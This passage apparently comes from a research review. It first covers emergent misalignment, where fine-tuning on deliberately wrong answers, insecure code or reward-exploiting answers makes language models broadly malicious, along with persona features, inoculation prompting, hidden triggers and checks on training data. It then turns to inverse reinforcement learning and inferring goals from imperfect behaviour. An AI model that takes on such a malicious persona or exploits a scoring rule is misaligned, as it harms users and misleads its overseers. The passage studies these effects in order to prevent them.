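Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They added or subtracted each one as the model answered to see which controlled misalignment.

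The most effective feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features concerned sarcasm and satire.

These results suggest how a narrow flaw could spread. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making wrong answers more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to say other things that character would say. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of evidence, where harmful answers add weight to the hypothesis that the assistant is malicious.

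### Careless errors and deliberate ones

Even the subtle errors in these datasets were deliberate, because a model had been told to make them. Wang and colleagues also trained on mistakes people had made naturally, including about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code. As long as the fine-tuned models stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active.

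One would expect this if models treated honest mistakes differently from sabotage, but there are other explanations. Training on human text could make the models incoherent within 5 to 10 steps, so those that were still coherent may have learned little from the errors. The phrasing may also matter, since *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that persona features carry over into misaligned behaviour more readily when the training text is structured or worded like model-generated answers.

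In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct comparison by measuring whether the model "believed" the answers it was trained on. An assistant that gives a wrong answer is mistaken if it takes the answer to be right, but looks dishonest if it takes it to be wrong. They sorted wrong answers into five levels, from small slips to nonsense. For a problem whose answer was 108, a slip might give 110, while one nonsensical solution misread the numbers and claimed that a tenth of 480 was 240.

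Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on each level separately. With mathematics training data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In trivia, cooking and sports too, the less probability the original model gave to the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became.

A second experiment taught models the same false claims in two ways. For each of 12 facts about recent events, one dataset came from a model told to assert a false outcome without admitting that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which that outcome was true. Both fine-tuned models stated the falsehood, but the model fine-tuned on the second dataset was less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. Misalignment was highest when a linear probe showed that the model still represented the true version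 as more truthful than the false one.

These results fit the idea that models distinguish error from deceit. They also fit a simpler explanation, that answers to which the model assigns very low probability produce a larger training loss and may therefore change the weights more. The natural mathematics errors are hard to reconcile with the first idea, since GPT-4o could presumably identify many of them as wrong. A better test, which none of these experiments included, would attribute the same wrong answers to a struggling student in one dataset and a saboteur in another, and ensure that the answers were equally predictable to the model in both.

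### Inoculation prompting

If a flaw spreads because the model has to account for it, then explaining the flaw in the prompt should limit the spread. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, and leave it out when the model is in use. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals.

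They then added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploit a scoring rule, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Misalignment fell sharply with all three. The models still showed the narrow trait they were trained on, so inoculation reduces the effect of insecure code on other behaviour but does not make the code secure.

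The prompt can work without mentioning malice. A prompt saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error, but that the model was otherwise helpful and honest, also prevented most of the misalignment from insecure code. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. An explanation compatible with poor skill can therefore work as well as one based on bad character.

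Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation "explains away" the apparent malice in the data. They also propose a more general mechanism, in which the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. The Spanish experiment favours the general mechanism, because speaking Spanish involves no malice to explain away.

The same reasoning gives a way to choose a prompt. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that bring out the flaw more strongly before training work better during training, so developers can compare prompts without training a model on each. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out harmful behaviour at all, possibly because the original model refuses. It proposes replacing the prompt with a small set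 of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait.

Inoculated models can still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The trained model behaved well with no system prompt, but harmless instructions, such as one to be "maximally truth-seeking", made it give misaligned answers. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

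Two changes to a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers reduced misalignment in the models trained on it. Under the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning, which often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. Both changes bring the training closer to Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where its researchers reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90%.

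*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make good traits, as well as bad ones, depend on the prompt's features. It is therefore better to add the prompt only to the examples that need it.

### Do models infer intent?

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute. General drift, the weakening of a model's earlier training that any fine-tuning might cause, can't explain it alone. Domingues and colleagues tested this explanation with eight open models and 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a matched control with the same prompts and good answers. The controls produced almost no misalignment.

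*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a narrower version of this explanation, that fine-tuning erodes safety training in particular. But Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with no safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Fine-tuning does cause some drift. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a measure of how robustly models play assigned personas fell by 38% to 47% after training on harmful data and by 26% after training on good medical advice.

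Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pose a stronger challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, where they argue that the effect depends on similarity to the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the training questions. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

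Li and colleagues also found that misalignment can take different forms inside a model. The directions in activation space associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned.

These findings are evidence against the idea that the model adopts a single evil persona in every context. But a model could still learn that its character is malicious in certain contexts, which would also explain why coding cues raised GPT-4o's misalignment from 20% to 65%. Similarity between the training data and the test questions doesn't by itself explain why the teaching request made such a difference when the code was the same, unless changing the request made the training data different enough from the test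 questions.

The models' self-reports are mixed evidence. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models rate their own intentions as more harmful, and that further training on good data partly reverses this. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* finds that self-reports depend on the dataset, and that some models act harmfully without describing themselves as harmful. There is little sign of hidden plans. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a model trained only on harmful examples followed aligned reasoning with a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 cases, and misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer in 5.

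The most cautious reading is that models learn which behaviours tend to occur together in text, and that deliberate-looking errors often occur alongside ill will. A model that learned this would behave much as if it had inferred intent, without working out why anyone made a particular mistake. The dataset of unpopular tastes supports this reading, since liking out-of-tune recorder solos is neither an error nor an attack.

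### Before fine-tuning on low-quality work

The pattern of errors is the first thing to check. Scattered mistakes among competent answers are probably less risky than answers that are all wrong in the same direction. Asking the original model the same questions also helps. If it strongly prefers the correct answers, the training will push it to state things it represents as false, and the examples need to be corrected, removed or given a prompt that accounts for them.

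Ordinary content filters are not enough. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of each false-fact dataset from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. Asking a leading model to predict the outcome doesn't work well either. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models asked directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system that combined ratings of how coherent and deliberate the flaws looked with other information scored 0.80. Removing examples based on its ratings improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions in most cases, but had no clear benefit in open conversation.

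A small share of bad data may be enough to cause harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that a random 5% of a bad-advice dataset, or about 300 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than the full set. Diluting the bad examples can hide misalignment without removing it. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% on standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. It was 25% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code.

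Training on good data afterwards seems to help more, but it needs careful testing. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment on their standard questions with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) saw a similarly fast recovery with financial advice, but the recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues still found 0.41% of answers misaligned under the coding prompt after 10,000 good examples.

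A small trial is therefore worth running before the full training, alongside a control that uses the same questions with correct answers. The tests should include unrelated questions, with and without the format, subject matter and prompts of the training data. They should also measure ability and coherence, so that a confused model isn't mistaken for a malicious one. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways, so separate results for behaviours such as deception and dangerous advice are more useful than a single score.

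If the flawed work has an innocent explanation, such as that it is a student's first attempt or an example for a class, the training prompts should state it. Varied explanations are probably safer than one fixed sentence, though the retest of the teaching control shows that they can also create a trigger.

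## Estimating goals and skill together from imperfect behaviour

A model fine-tuned on flawed code may pick up a motive for the flaws, although nobody told it how motives and mistakes relate. Researchers who want to infer a demonstrator's goal can specify that relation themselves. They choose a model of how agents fall short, estimate its parameters and the agents' goals at the same time, and check the result on behaviour whose goal they already know.

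### What random noise leaves out

Boltzmann rationality treats every mistake as random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people's planning errors are more systematic. People look only a limited distance ahead, and less far under time pressure, and they can stop exploring an option once it involves a large loss.

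Habits fit the formula even less well. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, on a line between A and B, wants A but takes three steps towards B out of habit. An observer who assumes β = 3 multiplies the odds of B by e³ at each step, and ends up with odds of about 8,100 to 1 in favour of B. Random mistakes would average out over time, but a habit repeats the same mistake, so more data would make the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

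People also act on false beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to the situation as the agent believes it to be. If those beliefs stay fixed, the calculation is

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs) × Πₜ P(aₜ | beliefs, goal).

For example, suppose coffee is on the left of a hall and tea is on the right, but 20% of visitors believe the reverse. If the two drinks are equally popular and visitors make no other mistakes, a visitor who walks left wants coffee with probability 80%. An observer who ignored false beliefs would be certain that the visitor wants coffee. If the visitor reaches the coffee and turns back, tea becomes the more likely goal.

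A driver who doesn't slow down for a cyclist may not have noticed the cyclist. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer biases in a driver's attention from the driver's actions. They tested the method on artificial agents driving in real traffic scenarios recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo.

When an agent's shortcomings have no obvious formula, imitation can learn them from examples. *GRAIL* (2026) trains policies on imperfect behaviour and uses them to recognise the goals of other agents. With six possible goals and 10% of each route visible, its three versions scored between 0.42 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect recognition. An earlier method scored 0.31, though the results varied a lot between runs.

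### Inferring how long an agent plans

Jacob and colleagues model the planning that leads to an action. They start with an anytime algorithm, which improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. For example, a search through a maze examines the places one move away in its first step and the places two moves away in its second. Whenever it stops, it returns the best action found so far.

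Each agent has a budget b, the number of steps it runs before acting. The budget is hidden and may change from one decision to the next, so the model gives each agent or group i a probability distribution over budgets, p(b | ηᵢ). Fitting the model means choosing the parameters θ of the reward function R and the parameters ηᵢ of the budget distributions to maximise the joint log-likelihood of all the recorded actions:

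Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ log Σ_b p(b | ηᵢ) π(a | s; R_θ, b).

The inner sum covers every budget the agent might have had. A 20-step search passes through all the shorter searches, so one run gives the predictions that would normally take 20 separate calculations, one for each budget.

The fit can separate goals from budgets because one goal has to explain choices of different difficulty. The agent in the earlier example settles for a blue star when the route to an orange one is hard to find. An observer might start out thinking that either star is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and that its budget is equally likely to be long enough or too short for the hard route. If agents make no random errors, seeing the agent take the blue star still leaves a one-in-three chance that it prefers orange. If it then takes the orange star in an easy maze, it must prefer orange and have a short budget.

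Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks:

- **Mazes.** Simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps headed for one of five exits, whose rewards the model had to infer.
- **A colour game.** A speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. Someone who considers how the listener will interpret the words may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple. The budget was the number of rounds of such reasoning.
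- **Chess.** The budget was the number of positions a player examined before moving.

The table shows how often each model predicted the agent's next action or, in the colour game, the colour the speaker meant. For the colour game and chess, the last two columns come from models fitted separately to players of different skill.

| Task | No planning | Alternative model | Hidden budget |
|---|---|---|---|
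| Mazes | 5% | 20% (Boltzmann noise) | 44% |
| Colour game | 83.3% | 83.9% (Boltzmann noise) | 84.0% |
| Chess | 42.06% | 43.77% (varying reliance on search) | 44.17% |

The hidden-budget model's large gain in the mazes came under ideal conditions, with simulated agents that planned exactly as the model assumed. It recovered their budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model showed no significant differences between them. The gains in accuracy were small with human data. When the researchers grouped the colour games by difficulty instead of skill, the hidden-budget model did slightly worse than Boltzmann noise, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

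The inferred budgets were more informative than the predictions. In the colour game, a model that took words literally fitted the weakest players, while a mixture of literal speech and reasoning about the listener fitted stronger players. In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's Elo rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The budget therefore reflects more than skill, since people probably think for longer against strong opponents or when they have more time.

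Jacob and colleagues also didn't have to infer a goal in the chess experiment. They assumed that players wanted to win, learned the value of positions from about 6 million human moves, and then fitted only the budgets. The experiment is good evidence that the method can estimate how much people plan, but not that it can recover an unknown goal at the same time.

Kim and colleagues went further by inferring a reward function together with a planning depth that varies with the situation. Their data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. They trained a policy for each of four planning depths, all with the same reward function, then trained another network to estimate how much weight to give each depth in each situation.

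| Method | Pedestrians' actions predicted | Drivers' actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Inferred reward, depth fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Inferred reward, depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Plain imitation still predicted actions best, but it does not separate what people want from what they do. Kim and colleagues divided the road crossings into ten types of situation. The inferred reward favoured moving forward over standing still in all ten, although people stood still more often in six of them. They presumably waited to cross safely rather than because they valued waiting.

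The better model of planning barely changed the inferred goal. The rewards it inferred correlated with those from the unlimited-foresight method at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the agreement between repeated runs of a single method. The estimates of planning depth were less reliable. On the highway, estimates of how a driver's planning depth changed near another car agreed only weakly between runs, so they are a poor basis for judging an individual driver.

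### Recognising the goal of a failed plan

People often plan part of the way, act, and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents this way. The agent searches until it has used up a randomly drawn budget, then follows its partial plan towards the most promising place it found. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

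To infer the agent's goal, the researchers' program keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action, and it extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it.

This method can identify a goal that the agent never reaches. In one maze, an agent wanted a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key could open only one door. The agent needed to collect two keys from the bottom of the maze. Instead, it picked up the first key it found, used it to open a door that brought it closer to the gem, and then got stuck. When the agent picked up that key, the program had not ruled out any of the three gems in the maze. It ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past that gem's door, and identified the blue gem as the goal when the agent unlocked the first door on the way to it.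 An observer who expected the agent to have a complete plan would have counted the wasted key as evidence against blue.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at several points in ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a method based on Boltzmann noise. When an agent turned back, the Boltzmann method was slow to revise its estimate because it treated undoing earlier steps as fairly likely to happen by chance.

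In a larger test, the researchers measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a route.

| Task | Possible goals | Partial planning | Boltzmann noise | Boltzmann noise, with the routes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
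| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did badly on the last three tasks mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations. When the researchers let it focus on situations they knew would occur, it beat partial planning on all four tasks at this stage, although it was behind on three of them a quarter of the way through. The main advantage of partial planning here is therefore speed. In the gem mazes, it averaged less than a second per step, compared with about two and a half minutes for the ordinary Boltzmann method.

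The inefficient routes in that test came from the same planning model that the program assumed. When five people produced the routes instead, the program still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% of the time in the block task.

### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

A ranking can make a model of planning unnecessary. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns from poor demonstrations ordered from worst to best. A neural network gives each situation a reward r, and the total for a trajectory determines how likely it is to be the better of two:

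P(τ₂ better than τ₁) = exp(Σ r in τ₂) / (exp(Σ r in τ₁) + exp(Σ r in τ₂)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the ranking. A second program then learns through practice to maximise those rewards.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the result depends on how skilled the demonstrators were. A ranking of the demonstrations instead shows what counts as improvement. For example, if three people pick up 2, 4 and 6 of the 20 pieces of litter in a room, and someone ranks them in that order, a reward of 1 per piece explains the ranking. That reward gives 20 points for a clean room, more than any of the demonstrations earned.

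The ranking is misleading when something else increases along with performance. If the three people worked for 10, 20 and 30 seconds, a reward of 0.2 per second would explain the ranking equally well, and a robot trained on that reward would waste time. Adding one bad demonstration, in which somebody works for 40 seconds and picks up a single piece, is enough to rule it out.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using 12 ranked demonstrations per game from partly trained artificial players. T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

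A good score doesn't prove that T-REX has inferred the right goal. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for longer games, much like the reward for time in the litter example, yet T-REX still beat the best demonstration. In Q*bert, it scored 32,346 against the best demonstration's 800, although its learned reward matched the true score poorly. It reached that score with a repeatable trick, not shown in any demonstration, that made an enemy jump off the edge.

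The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When paid workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their majority choices were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked on most of the simulated walking tasks when the researchers ranked an artificial learner's later attempts above its earlier ones. Records of someone practising may therefore be useful even if nobody has scored them, provided the person was improving.

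### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

If there is no ranking, it can still help to know who produced which demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, which learns an expert policy π* and each demonstrator's expertise together. In situation s, demonstrator i has an expertise ρᵢ(s) between 0 and 1, and the model predicts

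πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of possible actions).

A demonstrator with an expertise of 1 follows the expert policy, and one with an expertise of 0 chooses actions at random. Expertise can depend on the situation, so one demonstrator can be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

One demonstrator's choices in a single situation are not enough to separate their expertise from the expert policy. Suppose someone picks the left of two actions 80% of the time. The expert policy might always pick left, and the demonstrator might have an expertise of 0.6, meaning they follow that policy 60% of the time and choose at random otherwise (0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8). Or the demonstrator might be a perfect expert following a policy that picks left 80% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues proved that comparing demonstrators across situations that draw on overlapping skills can resolve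 this ambiguity if the skills each situation requires are already known.

ILEED estimated the expertise of five groups of chess players from endgames with only kings and pawns, without being given their ratings. From the lowest-rated group to the highest, the estimates were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. They rank the groups correctly but barely separate the top two. On the robot task Square, ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4% across seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for ordinary imitation with memory. With all the demonstrations, both reached 78.0%.

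ILEED helps most when the demonstrators' strengths differ. In a simulation with three specialists who acted almost at random outside their own area, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best specialist scored 0.44. When the specialists acted correctly half the time outside their area, ILEED scored 0.86 and the best specialist scored 0.90.

Because ILEED treats all errors as random, a mistake that most demonstrators share can look like expert behaviour. Pan and colleagues allow for errors that follow a pattern. They train a network to guess which demonstrator produced each action. Demonstrators mix good and bad actions in different proportions, so this helps to separate the two. They then query an expert to determine which group is good, and one query worked about as well as the five they normally used.

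The six simulated demonstrators mixed actions from one good policy and one poor policy, as the method assumes. When the share of good actions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the error in the estimated shares was below 0.004. When it ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the error was between 0.03 and 0.13, about as large as the shares. On one walking task, only 43% of the actions that the method initially labelled as good really were. After the learner had practised and the method had revised its labels, that figure rose to 92%.

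ILEED learns how an expert would act, but not the expert's goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends the idea to inferring rewards. In its experiments, the demonstrators' errors biased the reward inferred by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, while the new method removed this bias and came closer to the true reward.

### Demonstrators who act to show their goal

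A teacher may deviate from the best action on purpose, whereas every deviation discussed so far has been a shortcoming. In the earlier corridor that ends in a fork, a teacher could walk along the left-hand wall to show that the goal is on the left. A model that assumes efficient behaviour would treat this detour as a small mistake.

*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) gives an example in which an agent draws two coloured balls. Drawing orange then orange, or pink then orange, achieves goal 1. Drawing orange then pink achieves both goal 1 and goal 2. A naive tutor showing goal 1 uses any of these sequences, but a pedagogical tutor avoids orange then pink because it is ambiguous. It also avoids orange then orange, because pink then orange reveals the goal from the first ball.

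*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) is a larger study, in which simulated robot arms arranged three blocks to achieve any of 35 goals. The pedagogical teacher received extra reward during training whenever it could infer its own goal from what it had just done. In 500 test situations drawn from a list of ambiguous ones, where one arrangement could satisfy two goals, the pedagogical teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time and the naive teacher's 64%.

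The difference is smaller across all 35 goals than in these selected situations. The pedagogical teacher could infer its own goal from its demonstrations 95.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the naive teacher.

Learners can also prepare for ambiguity. A "pragmatic" learner received the same extra reward for making its own goals recognisable, while a "literal" learner did not. The table shows how often each learner correctly inferred the teacher's goal.

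| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 31% | 75% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61% | 76% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 50% | 80% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69% | 85% |

With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. However, the teacher always told the learner whether its guess was right, which is impossible with archived recordings. Knowing why someone made a recording is still useful, because a tutorial may contain deliberate exaggeration that a recording of everyday work probably doesn't.

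### Goal inference with language models

Language models can infer which goal fits some behaviour without a hand-written planning model. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gave them block-stacking actions and a list of possible goals. In one case, an agent put block A on S and then C on A, and the model picked the goal that included this stack. When the only action was putting down block D, which did not favour any goal, the model rated all the goals equally likely.

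These judgements rest on unstated assumptions about competence. As Liu and colleagues found with gambles, language models that reason before answering can greatly overestimate how rational people are. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) combine language models with explicit models of how agents plan. One sensible approach is to have the language model suggest possible goals and the planning model calculate how likely the behaviour would be given each one. Researchers can then see and change the assumptions about skill.

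The same methods can help explain a language model's mistakes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in grid worlds to find out whether the model's bad moves come from wrong beliefs, wrong preferences or a failure to act on either. It uses probes to read the model's beliefs about its situation and inverse reinforcement learning to infer its preferences. As a control, it applies the same inference to the actions of an optimal planner, and recovers the structure of the task much better from those. Without this control, researchers could not tell whether an unclear result came from the agent or the method.

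### Checking the fit where the goal is known

The best test of a method for estimating goals and skill uses the same kind of demonstrators as the real data, with goals that researchers assigned or that the demonstrators stated beforehand. Researchers should fit the method without access to these goals and score it on how often it recovers them, since predicting actions well is not enough.

The test set should include failures, detours and situations of varying difficulty. If every route is short and successful, a careful planner and a hasty one will behave alike, and researchers can't tell from the data which model of error is right. Grouping the results by how much of each trajectory the method has seen also helps, because a method that works well on complete routes may be too slow for a robot that has to offer help halfway through.

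Simulated agents are useful for finding bugs, but some should plan differently from the model being tested. In the block task, the accuracy of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated agents used a cruder estimate of their distance from the goal. This was partly because these agents behaved almost at random, so it's worth checking whether people can identify the goals in such cases before blaming the method.

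Tests of a reward learned from rankings should include trajectories better than any of the demonstrations, because the reward has to extrapolate to them. If none are available, researchers should watch how a policy trained on the reward behaves. A robot that stretches out its work or repeats one high-reward trick has probably learned to pursue something that merely accompanied success in the demonstrations. The next demonstrations collected should then show success without that feature, or the feature without success.

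## Judging inferred values when the assumed skill may be wrong

Suppose someone chooses A over B 70% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, the log-odds of choosing A equal β times the difference in value between A and B. The inferred difference is therefore ln(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 0.85/β.

| Assumed β | Inferred value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 4.24 |
| −1 | −0.85 |

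A reliable chooser with this record must be almost indifferent between the two options, an unreliable one must strongly prefer A, and someone who tends to pick the worse option must prefer B. Every row predicts 70%, so watching the person make the same choice again, however many times, would not show which row is right.

Methods that estimate goals and skill together can distinguish between the rows only by assuming how people fall short, such as through random errors or limited search. Those assumptions may be wrong, so it matters how much an inferred value depends on them.

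### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into a policy. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which is the best evidence behaviour could provide, any reward function fits, because some planner would turn it into the observed policy. An assistant that relies on behaviour alone therefore has no safe course of action. Whatever it does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

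When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Here, each explanation pairs an assumed skill with inferred values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and found three absurd pairs that are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

| Reward function | Planner | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
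|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything the person would not do |

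In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd pair is such a description plus a few lines of code, so it can't be much more complex than the simplest pair. The proof assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Simplicity still fails to rule out the absurd pairs when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length.

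A sensible explanation has to contain more detail, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than the absurd ones.

Another of their results, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is that reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program (see the rows for β = 1 and β = −1 in the first table). Even if the true explanation were the simplest one, the version with both signs reversed would be nearly as simple.

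### What can narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. But the agreement has limits, and the paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

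Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to charm him by letting him win. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below 50%, she wants Bob to win. An observer would still have to know which part of her decision procedure represents the chance of winning, which is much harder to find in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

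Known goals are often the most practical source of evidence. In the first example, suppose we add a drawback to A that we know lowers A's value to the person by 1. The rows that used to give the same prediction now give different predictions.

| Assumed β | Predicted share choosing A after the cost is added |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 66% |
| −1 | 86% |

This test assumes that the person dislikes the cost and makes decisions the same way as before. Without such assumptions, the absurd pairs would fit any result. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply similar reasoning to beliefs. Behaviour alone doesn't identify both preferences and beliefs, but in some games the payoffs are known, which helps to identify the players' beliefs.

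### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead of choosing one in advance. They trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward function into a policy like the demonstrator's. To infer an unknown goal, they could then keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's output matched the observed behaviour.

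Because of the impossibility result, they had to make assumptions. Both versions of their method assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also required tasks where the demonstrator's reward was known. The other assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, and began with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner.

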